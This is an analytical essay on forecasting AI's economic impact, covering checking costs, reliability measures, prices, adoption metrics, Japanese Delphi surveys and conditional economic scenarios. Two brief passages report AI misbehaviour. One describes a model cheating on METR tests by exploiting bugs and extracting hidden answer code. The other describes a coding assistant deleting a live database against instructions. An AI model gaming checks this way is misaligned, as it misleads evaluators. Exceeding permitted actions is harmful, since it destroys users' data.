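Suppose an AI attempt costs $2 and a human does the job for $60. Someone checks every AI attempt and always spots a failure, and failed jobs go back to the human. If checking costs *c* and the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a job is 2 + *c* + 60 × (1 − *p*). This is less than $60 when

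*p* > (2 + *c*) / 60

If checking costs $10, using AI saves money when its success rate is above 20%. At $50, the success rate must be above about 87%. Above $58, even a perfect AI would not be worth using, because checking its work would cost as much as doing the job.

If checking costs $10, an AI that fails three times out of four still lowers the average cost from $60 to $57. A rule that counts a capability only when it is as cheap and reliable as a human would exclude this AI, even though a sensible employer would use it.

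If costs keep the same proportions for longer and shorter jobs, the same model could be worth using on week-long tasks or only on very short ones, depending entirely on the cost of checking. On the original time-horizon curve for Opus 4.5, success stays above 20% for tasks up to about 50 hours, which is longer than any task METR used, but above 87% only for tasks up to about 12 minutes. Much of the early use of AI should therefore be in work that is slow to do but quick to check. Programming often fits because tests can catch many errors automatically, while legal research often doesn't because a reviewer may have to repeat much of it.

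The example counts checking as an expense only for AI, but many firms also check human work. If the human's work also needs a $50 check, using a human costs $110, and AI is cheaper if its reliability is above 52/110, or about 47%. A survey question that compares AI with "human labour" should state whether the cost of that labour includes review.

A firm could also skip checking. Each failure then costs some amount *L* instead of sending the job back to the human, and AI is cheaper when 2 + (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than 60. If a mistake costs $600, the success rate *p* has to be above about 90%. If it costs $6,000, *p* has to be above 99%, which is the limit of what the time horizon data cover.

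### What a success rate leaves out

A 50% success rate could come from a system that always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half, or from one that passes each task on half its attempts. METR's results are somewhere in between. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a system using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across the whole suite. When an AI attempted a task several times, the results were all passes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

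This limits how much an employer can gain by rerunning the AI. If every task were a coin flip, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time, but if only the mixed third are coin flips, five attempts raise success from 50% to 66%. However, a firm that learns which tasks the AI always passes can give it those and keep the rest. It couldn't do this if failures were random.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured several of these properties separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models, released over about two years, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, with five runs per task. Their score for consistent outcomes averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The score is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time.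 They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, and asked each model how confident it was in its answer.

Overall reliability had improved only slightly over those two years, although accuracy had risen a lot. Models coped well with broken tools, but many were still sensitive to rewording. Their stated confidence had become more accurate on average, but on the assistant tasks it was no better at separating successes from failures, which a firm would need to do to decide which outputs to check. The evidence is fairly narrow, since the customer service test had only 26 usable tasks and each test used a single software setup. It still suggests that a forecast of accuracy isn't enough to predict reliability.

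Success rates also count every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues measure risk as the chance that a system breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does, and they keep this out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calculates risk the same way and notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Replit's AI coding assistant, for example, deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In the earlier example, *L* is usually small but occasionally enormous, and the enormous cases can determine whether the system is worth using.

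Such cases are rare, so a short test will probably miss them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more test runs where mistakes have greater consequences. It also recommends setting separate minimum scores for measures such as task success and rule compliance before testing begins. A survey could likewise ask when a system will meet several minimums at once, though respondents would have more to keep in mind.

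Cheating can distort a success rate even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden shortcuts, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
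| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings, which is more than the gap between 50% and 80% success for Opus 4.5. A forecast question that depends on METR's numbers therefore has to specify how to count cheating. Cheating also matters to employers, because a cheap check will miss work that the AI has rigged to pass it.

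### Three different prices

The future price of AI can mean at least three things. The simplest is the price per *token*, a piece of text about the size of a short word, because AI companies usually charge by the token. An employer cares more about the price per completed task, which is total spending on attempts divided by the number of tasks completed. A researcher tracking progress might ask for the price at a fixed benchmark score, which is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches that score on a standard test.

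These prices can move in opposite directions. Suppose last year's best model cost $10 per million tokens, used 100,000 tokens per attempt, and succeeded half the time. An attempt cost $1 and a completed task $2. This year's best model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 600,000 per attempt because it reasons for longer. An attempt now costs $3, and with a 90% success rate a completed task costs $3.33. A small new model also succeeds half the time, for 10 cents an attempt. The price per token has halved and the price of matching last year's success rate has fallen by 90%, yet a firm that always uses the best model pays two-thirds more per completed task. The firm may accept the higher price because fewer jobs go back to a human.

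Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of AI runs with that of a human engineer at about $144 an hour. More than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have cost. This figure covers only successful runs, which a program checked, so a real firm would also have to pay for failed attempts and human review. The cost can also be hard to predict, since Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of computing a model used on the same task varied widely from run to run.

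For open-ended work, even the price per completed task is hard to define, because there is always more to improve. METR instead measures the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a human and an AI get the same improvement for the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it considers very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and each was a better buy than a person only at budgets below its horizon.

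This makes a condition like LEAP's "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" awkward to apply. On work like the speed contest, the cost of AI relative to a person depends on how large an improvement the employer wants, and if that improvement is large enough, the AI may not achieve it at any price.

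## Choosing a measure of adoption

An AI system can be reliable and cheap and still have almost no users. To ask for a forecast of adoption, a survey writer has to choose something countable, such as workers, firms, hours, taxi rides, dollars or kilowatt-hours. Adoption can differ severalfold between measures, even for the same country in the same year, so a forecast of "AI adoption" means little unless we know which measure the forecaster had in mind.

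### The parts of an adoption question

In the LEAP survey, Murphy and colleagues asked what proportion of US adults will report using AI for companionship at least once a day by the start of 2028, 2031 and 2041. This measure counts people who report daily use in a nationally representative opinion poll. As a baseline, respondents saw a July 2025 poll in which 6% of adults said they did this.

Adoption figures depend heavily on how much use counts as adoption. In the same poll, 16% of adults had used AI for companionship at some point, nearly three times the daily figure. The same is true of business surveys. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, a trade press article, reports that 88% of small businesses have used AI, 74% use it at least occasionally, and 44% use it frequently.

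The population surveyed can matter even more. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census Bureau's figure for all US businesses with employees was about 23% that month. The owners Goldman Sachs surveyed had all been through its entrepreneurship programme, and were probably keener than most on new tools. The questions in the two surveys were also worded differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to who answered.

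Some data sources stop tracking adoption accurately as AI becomes more common. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, meaning that the abstract contains at least one AI keyword. The median expert expected 25% to 30%, up from 2% or 3% in 2022. Several respondents objected that scientists will take AI for granted and stop mentioning it, just as nobody now mentions using a computer in an abstract. The measured share could then fall while actual use rises.

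The baseline needs to be in the same unit as the question. Murphy and colleagues also asked what percentage of teaching hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI tools. The background they gave included the share of students who had ever used AI (75% worldwide) and the share who used ChatGPT for schoolwork every week (49%), neither of which is a share of hours. These figures probably added to respondents' confusion about the question, though they may not have caused it. Respondents interpreted the question in opposing ways, and Murphy and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

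The measurement date can also vary, because a poll taken up to twelve months before the deadline can settle the companionship question. If use were doubling every year, the oldest acceptable poll would show half as much use as the newest.

### Weighting each task by its hours

The deployment-weighted sum from the taxi example also works for jobs. If *w*ᵢ is task *i*'s share of all work hours, and *u*ᵢ(*t*) is the share of those hours in which people use AI at time *t*, then

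*D*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*t*)

Take an invented economy with only three tasks:

| Task | Share of work hours (*w*) | Can AI do it? | Share of the task's hours with AI (*u*) | *w* × *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 10% | Yes | 50% | 5% |
| Answering customers | 30% | Yes | 10% | 3% |
| Repairing machines | 60% | No | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 8% |

Three correct measures of the same economy give different numbers. AI can do two thirds of the tasks, those tasks take up 40% of the hours, and people use AI in only 8% of the hours.

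The feasible share of hours and *D* also respond to different events. If engineers built a robot that could repair machines, the feasible share would jump from 40% to 100%, but *D* would stay at 8% until somebody bought the robots. If customer service staff adopted AI as readily as report writers have, *D* would rise to 20% without any technical progress.

A harder problem is that AI changes the weights by changing how long tasks take. One LEAP respondent asked how to count a brief that used to take five hours and now takes 30 minutes with AI. Suppose a lawyer writes two such briefs in a 40-hour week. The briefs used to take 10 hours, so AI has changed 25% of her old work. They now take one hour, so if she fills the time she saves with work that doesn't use AI, AI assists only 2.5% of her current week.

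Surveys that ask workers about their current hours produce the second kind of figure, so they give the least weight to AI where it saves the most time. If AI takes over a task completely, the task has no human hours left and drops out of the sum. A low *D* could therefore mean that hardly anyone uses AI, or that AI has already replaced the people who would have used it.

A researcher could avoid this by fixing the weights in a base year, before AI had much effect. But she would then have to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and tasks invented since the base year would have no weight.

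### The LEAP adoption questions

Murphy and colleagues included five questions that show how much adoption measures can vary. The table gives the median expert's forecast for each question, and the last column gives the range containing the middle half of the experts' 50% values.

| What the question counts | Baseline shown | Year | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% | 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% |
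| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.27% | 2030 | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| US electricity used to train and run AI | 1% | 2030 | 7% | 5% to 10% |
| US adults using AI for companionship daily | 6% | 2030 | 15% | 10.9% to 25% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that AI helped discover | 0% | 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% |

The question on work hours comes closest to *D*(*t*). Its answer will come from a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The study used 3,216 people's own reports of how much they used AI. It gives a range, and the organizers take the midpoint. The median forecast of 18% is nine times the baseline that respondents saw, but about four times the 4.1% in a later version of the study. Members of the public expected 10%.

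Respondents who gave low forecasts for work hours often pointed to jobs such as bartending and plumbing, where they saw little use for generative AI. In the formula's terms, they thought tasks with a near-zero *u* make up much of the total *w*. Those who gave high forecasts often argued that office software already has AI built in, so *u* will rise quickly for everyone who works at a computer. Both arguments can be right, so a forecaster needs to estimate the size of both effects. Built-in AI also makes self-reports less reliable, because people may not know they are using it.

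Superforecasters were much less optimistic than the experts about driverless trips, with a median forecast of 8% for 2030. The public's median was 12%. One respondent with a high forecast assumed that Waymo's fleet would keep growing 2.3-fold each year, which would give it 2.5 million rides a day by the end of 2030, or 18% of the market. This calculation held the total number of ride-hailing trips constant. If cheap driverless rides helped the market grow by half, the same 2.5 million rides would be 12% of it. The share also counts a five-minute ride the same as a long trip to the airport, and leaves out driverless trucks and private cars.

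The July 2025 poll behind the companionship question did not define companionship, but the organizers will accept polls about "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships" to settle the forecast. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice after an argument might say no to the first wording and yes to the second. A pollster who used the longer list could therefore find more daily users than in 2025 even if nobody had changed their habits.

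Sales of AI-discovered drugs lag the use of AI to discover them by many years. The question covers drugs approved in the target year or the year before, and drugs have taken an average of 10.5 years from first human trials to approval. At that pace, most drugs that count for 2040 would enter trials around 2029. Unless trials become much faster, a forecast for 2040 is therefore largely a forecast of how drug companies will work in the late 2020s.

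Weighting drugs by sales makes AI's share depend more on luck. Suppose 100 drugs qualify and AI discovered ten of them. If all the drugs sell equally well, AI's share is 10%. If one of AI's ten sells twenty times as much as each of the other drugs, the share is 24%.

The experts forecast 25% for 2040. Superforecasters forecast 45%, although they usually expected less from AI than the experts did. Part of the disagreement may be over which drugs count. A drug qualifies if its developers made "significant use" of AI in a process that probably wouldn't have happened without the AI available since 2022. Some respondents expect AI to be a standard laboratory tool by 2040. Almost any new drug might then qualify, regardless of how much of the thinking people had done.

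### How a new wording changed the Census Bureau's figure

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they use AI. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share of firms using AI by this measure rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. But a bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements or do its taxes could reasonably answer no, because it wasn't using AI to produce the goods it sells.

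In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions". The first result was 17.3%, rising to about 18% by the end of the year.

The rate has kept rising since, reaching 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied. It rose about seven percentage points in nearly eleven months, roughly as much as it had risen at once when the wording changed.

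The bureau then changed the question again. An executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" from October 19, with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and, for the two weeks to November 1, 25.0%. The figure had sometimes moved further than that between surveys with identical wording, so the new name doesn't seem to have made much difference. But the bureau also gave new examples, such as pricing and quality control. These may have reminded some firms of AI they use while the odd name put others off, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

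A change in the wording of a survey question can make a good forecast look wrong. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. An equally good forecast made in September for December would have looked far too low, because the bureau changed the question between those months. Forecasters can't be expected to predict that. Organizers of expert surveys can reduce the risk by quoting the adoption question's exact wording in the forecast question and stating what they will do if it changes.

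There is also no dependable way to convert one measure into another. The European Union's survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Five times as many firms say they do as say they use AI in production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms used AI in production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) applied the European pattern to that figure and estimated that 34% used AI for some purpose. When the Census Bureau asked firms later that year whether they used AI in any business function, half that share said they did. The St. Louis Fed suspects that a list of specific technologies prompts firms to report uses that a general question misses, and more detailed one-off supplements to the Census survey did find higher rates.

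Counting firms also gives a five-person bakery the same weight as a bank. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use grew over the next few months among firms with at least 20 employees. This growth raises the employment-weighted rate more than the unweighted rate, because most firms have fewer than 20 employees.

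The 32% is the share of workers whose firm uses AI somewhere, perhaps in a single department, not the share who use AI themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

### Users, hours, spending and revenue

Whether AI adoption has gone up or down can depend on how it is measured. Suppose an office has 100 employees. Last year, 20 of them used AI for two hours a week each, and the office paid $30 a month per user. This year, 40 of them use it for half an hour a week each, at $10 a month per user. The number of users has doubled, but total use has halved from 40 to 20 hours a week, and monthly spending has fallen by a third, from $600 to $400.

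Large surveys show a similar contrast between how many use AI and how much they use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives and found that 69% of their firms use AI, but the executives themselves use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

Spending can also rise while hours of use fall. If the office replaces its chatbot with an AI agent that processes invoices overnight, its bill might go up tenfold even though no employee spends time with the agent. A survey of workers would then record less AI use than before.

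Adding up the revenue of AI companies can overstate what their customers spend, because it can count the same money twice. If a customer pays $20 for a writing app, and the app's maker pays $12 of that to the company whose model it uses, the two companies report $32 of revenue between them. Revenue also includes payments for AI that people use in their spare time, and it excludes free use. It is a fairly good measure of the AI industry, but a poor guide to how much work people do with AI.

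Even a perfect count of assisted hours wouldn't measure how much work AI does. An hour in which a lawyer asks a chatbot for one synonym and an hour in which the chatbot drafts most of a contract could both count as assisted. So if 18% of work hours are assisted in 2030, AI will not necessarily be doing 18% of the work.

AI's contribution could be much smaller than the 18% of work hours it would assist. Suppose that assisted work would take 25% longer without AI. The 18 assisted hours in every 100 would then have taken 22.5, so AI would save 4.5 hours out of 104.5, or a little over 4%. A larger time saving would give a larger result.

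The median LEAP expert does not appear to expect mass replacement by 2030 either. Murphy and colleagues asked about the number of jobs in six white-collar occupations, including lawyers and software developers. The median forecast was 2% growth between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% at the recent pace. So the panel expects much more AI assistance and slower hiring, at least in these occupations.

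### Electricity and investment as substitutes

AI use is hard to measure, so forecasters might instead predict electricity consumption, which meters record accurately without relying on people to remember how often they used a chatbot. The median LEAP expert expects AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040.

There is no official figure for AI's share of electricity use, because meters don't record what the electricity is for. The baseline of 1% for 2024 is the organizers' own estimate. The question covers all electricity used by servers designed for AI, whatever they are running. It leaves out the electricity used by AI on phones and ordinary servers.

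Electricity use is also only loosely connected to useful work. If the number of tasks people give AI doubles while the energy per task halves, electricity use stays the same. Failed attempts use power too, and so does training a model that never attracts customers. In one estimate the organizers showed respondents, training and development account for 40% of AI's energy use. Some LEAP respondents expected better chips to hold consumption down, while others expected cheaper computing to encourage so much extra use that consumption would rise anyway. Both groups could be right about how much people will use AI and still give very different electricity forecasts.

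Relative to the size of the forecast, experts disagreed less about electricity use than about the other outcomes in the table. This doesn't show that they know more about it, because many of them started from the same published projections by consultancies and research institutes and may share the same errors. Electricity use is still the right thing to forecast for a company planning power stations, because the company has to supply the power whether or not the computing is useful.

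Investment is a weaker proxy for adoption. LEAP's median forecast is that global private investment in AI will reach $260 billion in 2030, up from about $130 billion in 2024. Both figures refer to a data series from Our World in Data, which warns that the series probably underestimates the total. It covers startups that have raised more than $1.5 million, and may miss spending by publicly traded companies, firms' internal research, government funding and data centre construction. Measured investment could also fall for reasons unrelated to adoption, for example if a few large AI companies went public and stopped raising private money.

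Investors also pay for AI years before anyone uses it, based on the demand they expect. A boom in investment may therefore show only that investors are optimistic. And if AI companies earn enough from customers to pay for their own growth, private investment could shrink just as use rises quickly.

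## Linking capability to use: paired dates and conditional scenarios

If engineers forecast when AI could do a job and economists forecast when most firms will use it, we can't estimate the delay by subtracting one date from the other, because the two groups may have had different AI systems in mind. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking the same people about both capability and use. They can ask for the year each technology becomes possible and the year people can use it. They can also describe a level of AI capability and ask what the economy would look like if AI reached it.

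### Two dates for each technology

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research body, has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. It uses the *Delphi method*, in which organizers ask the same people the same questions more than once and show them the group's earlier answers before each new round. The eleventh survey covered 702 topics in seven fields, according to NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019). It had 6,697 respondents in its first round and 5,352 in its second. The science ministry, MEXT, says the core respondents came from NISTEP's standing network of experts and others came from organizations that topic panel members recommended.

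For each topic, respondents estimated when it would be realised technically anywhere in the world and then when it would be realised in society in Japan. Technical realisation means a technology reaches its intended performance, for example when researchers in a laboratory can see how to develop it. Social realisation means people can use it as a product or service or, for some topics, that it has become widespread.

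These definitions make the lag between the two dates hard to interpret. The lag includes the time a technology takes to reach Japan, which could be long if the technology needs new laws. For many topics, it also ends when the product becomes available, however few people buy it, so the date of social realisation is often much earlier than the date of wide adoption.

The survey's information technology and services field had 107 topics and 794 respondents. The table gives the median dates for some of the AI topics.

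| Topic | Technical realisation, worldwide | Social realisation, Japan | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning tools for beginners become widespread | 2024 | 2025 | 1 |
| Unmanned farming with self-driving tractors | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |
| AI generates text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 2027 | 2029 | 2 |
| AI holds conversations that feel natural to people | 2028 | 2030 | 2 |
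| AI does secretarial work such as scheduling and drafting reports | 2027 | 2030 | 3 |
| AI writes, debugs and tests software | 2029 | 2032 | 3 |
| AI automates most work, and about 30% of working-age people don't work | 2032 | 2036 | 4 |
| AI drafts and amends legal texts | 2028 | 2033 | 5 |

The median lag across the first 100 topics in the field's list is two years, and only nine of those topics have a lag of five years or more. The longest lag in the field is six years, for consumers making at least 30% of their everyday payments in cryptocurrency.

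The form made small lags hard to measure. Respondents chose from five-year periods such as 2026–2030, so someone who expected a technology in 2026 and its use in 2030 would have ticked the same period for both. An average lag of two years could mean that 60% of respondents ticked the same period for both dates and 40% ticked the next period for social realisation (0.4 × 5 = 2).

The dates also move when NISTEP repeats the question. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) reports that, in the previous survey, asking again made the expected date two or three years later for around 20% of topics. If only one of a topic's two dates moves that far, a two-year lag can double or disappear. We therefore shouldn't read much into the difference between a one-year lag and a three-year lag.

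Some topics don't have two meaningful dates. Respondents forecast that a society in which 30% of working-age people don't work would be "technically" realised in 2032, but it is unclear what that means. Some may have dated the AI that would make it possible, and others the unemployment. The topic on machine-learning tools is about the tools becoming widespread, so even its technical date seems to require adoption. Respondents gave 2035 for both dates of a topic about society agreeing on how people and machines should coexist, perhaps because they saw no difference between the questions.

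The lag can vary widely between technologies. The Institute for Future Engineering, which has worked on the surveys under contract, summarised a round from the mid-2000s in 未来工学研究所 (2012). Respondents expected about 60% of that round's topics to be technically realised between 2011 and 2015, but their dates for use in society were spread from 2011 to 2030.

Events can change the lag too. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, NISTEP followed up its eleventh survey with *Perspectives of Science and Technology in the post COVID-19 era*. Respondents now expected developments in automation, online communication and new ways of working to arrive sooner. Much of the technology for working from home already existed, so the pandemic may have changed people's reasons for using it more than it changed what engineers could build.

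### Checking the Japanese forecasts

NISTEP has had old topics checked, but the results provide little information about the lag between capability and use. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (未来工学研究所 [Institute for Future Engineering], 2011) covers topics from the first five surveys, which NISTEP assessed about 20 years after each survey. About 70% had come true at least in part. The share that had fully come true fell from 28% for the first survey (1970) to 10% for the fifth (1991).

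For every survey after the first, more than half the topics were only "partly realised". That category could include a technology that works in a laboratory but has no customers, which is the case a paired forecast should identify. To check a predicted lag between feasibility and use, an assessor would need the year each technology became possible and the year people could use it.

Both years can be hard to establish. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) describes a newer check of topics from the 1990s, in which assessors searched for public evidence that topics had come true and sent experts a questionnaire about those the assessors couldn't judge objectively.

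At least one AI topic seems to have arrived well before its forecast dates. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, by the NISTEP researchers 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), describes its conversation as so natural that it feels like talking to a person. If that description is right, people were using the technology in 2023, five years before the experts' date for technical realisation and seven years before their date for use in Japan. The lag between realisation and use was months rather than the two years the experts forecast. However, ChatGPT is a well-known exception to slow adoption, so it doesn't show that the forecast lags for other topics are too long.

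NISTEP began a newer survey, its twelfth, in June 2024, with about 836 topics and a horizon of 2055 (NISTEP, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い*, 2024). It published the final report on March 6, 2026, according to the science journalist 小岩井 (2026).

### Adding a lag to a date

The date of use equals the date of feasibility plus the lag between them. A forecaster has only probabilities for the feasibility date and the lag, so they cannot simply add two known numbers.

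Suppose AI will become able to do some task in either 2028 or 2036, and people will start using it for that task either 2 or 10 years later. All of these are equally likely, and the lag doesn't depend on the date. There are four combinations:

- 2028 + 2 = 2030
- 2028 + 10 = 2038
- 2036 + 2 = 2038
- 2036 + 10 = 2046

Each combination of feasibility date and lag has a 25% chance. Only early feasibility followed by a short lag leads to use by 2032, so the chance of use by that year is 25%, although the chance of feasibility by then is 50%.

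Adding the median lag to the median feasibility date can give a badly wrong median date of use. Suppose feasibility comes in 2028, 2030 or 2040 and the lag is 1, 2 or 15 years, with the values at each stage equally likely and the two stages independent. The medians are 2030 and 2 years, which add up to 2032. But the nine possible dates of use, in order, are 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2041, 2042, 2043, 2045 and 2055, so the true median is 2041. It is later because a long delay at either stage is enough to make use late, and five of the nine combinations include one.

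Subtracting medians can mislead in a similar way, and NISTEP's published lags are differences between a group's median dates. For example, one expert might expect technical realisation in 2025 and use in 2035, a second might expect 2030 and 2031, and a third 2035 and 2036. The group's median dates, 2030 and 2035, are five years apart, but the experts' own lags are ten years, one year and one year, so the median lag is one year.

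The calculations above also assume that the lag is unrelated to the date of feasibility. In the example with four combinations, early feasibility might always bring the ten-year lag, because employers and regulators have had no time to prepare, while late feasibility always brings the two-year lag. Use would then begin in 2038 in either case, and the chance of use by 2032 would be zero. Alternatively, whatever speeds up AI research might also speed up adoption, so that early feasibility always brings the short lag and late feasibility the long one. Use would then begin in 2030 or 2046, and the chance of use by 2032 would be 50%. The chance therefore ranges from 0 to 50% depending on how the date and the lag are related, even if the forecaster's probabilities for each stay the same.

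Paired dates make some mistakes easy to spot. People can't use a system that doesn't exist, so a respondent who predicts use before feasibility has probably misread a question. Similarly, the chance of use by a given year can't be higher than the chance of feasibility by that year.

This check works only if both questions are about the same achievement. Many people ask a chatbot for legal advice without thinking it is as good as a lawyer. If a survey defines feasibility as matching a lawyer but counts any request for legal advice as use, a careful respondent should give use an earlier date than feasibility.

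A survey writer can ask about use separately for each possible feasibility date, which avoids assuming that the lag between feasibility and use is independent of that date. The answers are *conditional forecasts*, meaning forecasts that assume a stated scenario has come true. Suppose a respondent sees a 60% chance of use by 2032 if AI can first do the task in 2028, and no chance if it can't do it until 2036. If she gives each date a 50% chance, her overall chance of use by 2032 is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

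### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used conditional forecasts to study the US economy. Their final sample, surveyed from October 2025 to February 2026, had 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. For most results, they group the company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

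The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour. Even so, only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (about 3%) completed it, and the researchers later excluded some of them for not meeting their criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for experience and continent, but did not weight the other groups. People willing to spend a day on the survey may also be unusually interested in AI, which these weights wouldn't correct.

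Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. The table gives some examples from each.

| Scenario | Research | Office and software work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Handles half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unloads dishwashers in some homes |
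| Moderate | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days | Washes dishes as fast as people and drives taxis anywhere people can |
| Rapid | Does years of research in months or days | Surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents | Helps in any home or factory in the world |

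According to the instructions, the scenarios describe capability rather than adoption, and regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. AI counted as capable of a task only if it could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so the scenarios cover cost and reliability as well as technical feasibility. In the rapid scenario, an employer could already buy a system that does a paralegal's work at no greater cost and with no more mistakes. Any delay in adoption would have to come from things like laws, habits and the work of reorganizing the firm.

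Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best overall match for AI in 2030. Economists gave average probabilities of 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. The averages for slow and rapid progress were 45.0% and 12.6% among superforecasters, and 40.8% and 18.1% among the public. Most respondents in every group thought moderate or rapid progress was more likely than slow progress.

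### Fast AI, ordinary growth

Respondents also forecast economic outcomes, both *unconditionally* and assuming that a particular scenario had come true. The unconditional forecast accounts for everything the respondent thinks might happen. The table gives each group's median forecasts for the middle of the century.

| Group | GDP growth a year, 2045–2049, overall | GDP growth if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050, overall | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
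|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Although the economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, their overall forecast for growth from 2025 to 2029 was also 2.5% a year, close to the average of about 2.4% over the previous five years. This was still more optimistic than most of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, eight of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

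Part of the explanation is that economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. The scenario raised the median economist's long-run growth forecast by one percentage point, so it adds only about 0.14 points to average growth. Even if economists expected 10% growth in the rapid scenario, an increase of 7.5 points, it would add only about one point (0.14 × 7.5 = 1.05).

In their written explanations, the economists most often attributed modest growth to the slow and uneven spread of new technology. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. In other words, many of them expected a long lag even for AI that was cheap and reliable. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, or shortages of energy and chips.

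An extra percentage point of annual growth still matters over 25 years. The researchers calculate that the economy would reach $54.7 trillion by 2050 under the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion under their overall forecasts.

*Labour force participation* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to be 61.0% at the start of 2030, with conditional forecasts of 61.5% if AI progress was slow and about 59% if it was rapid. The difference between the two scenarios, a little over two points, is somewhat smaller than the drop at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic but would probably last much longer.

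The economists forecast that by 2050 labour force participation will be 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid, a gap that has grown to 4.2 percentage points. In a population of about 270 million adults, that is roughly 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million lost jobs. Participation would fall by nearly three points even with slow AI progress, for reasons such as ageing, so AI would account for only part of the fall to 55%.

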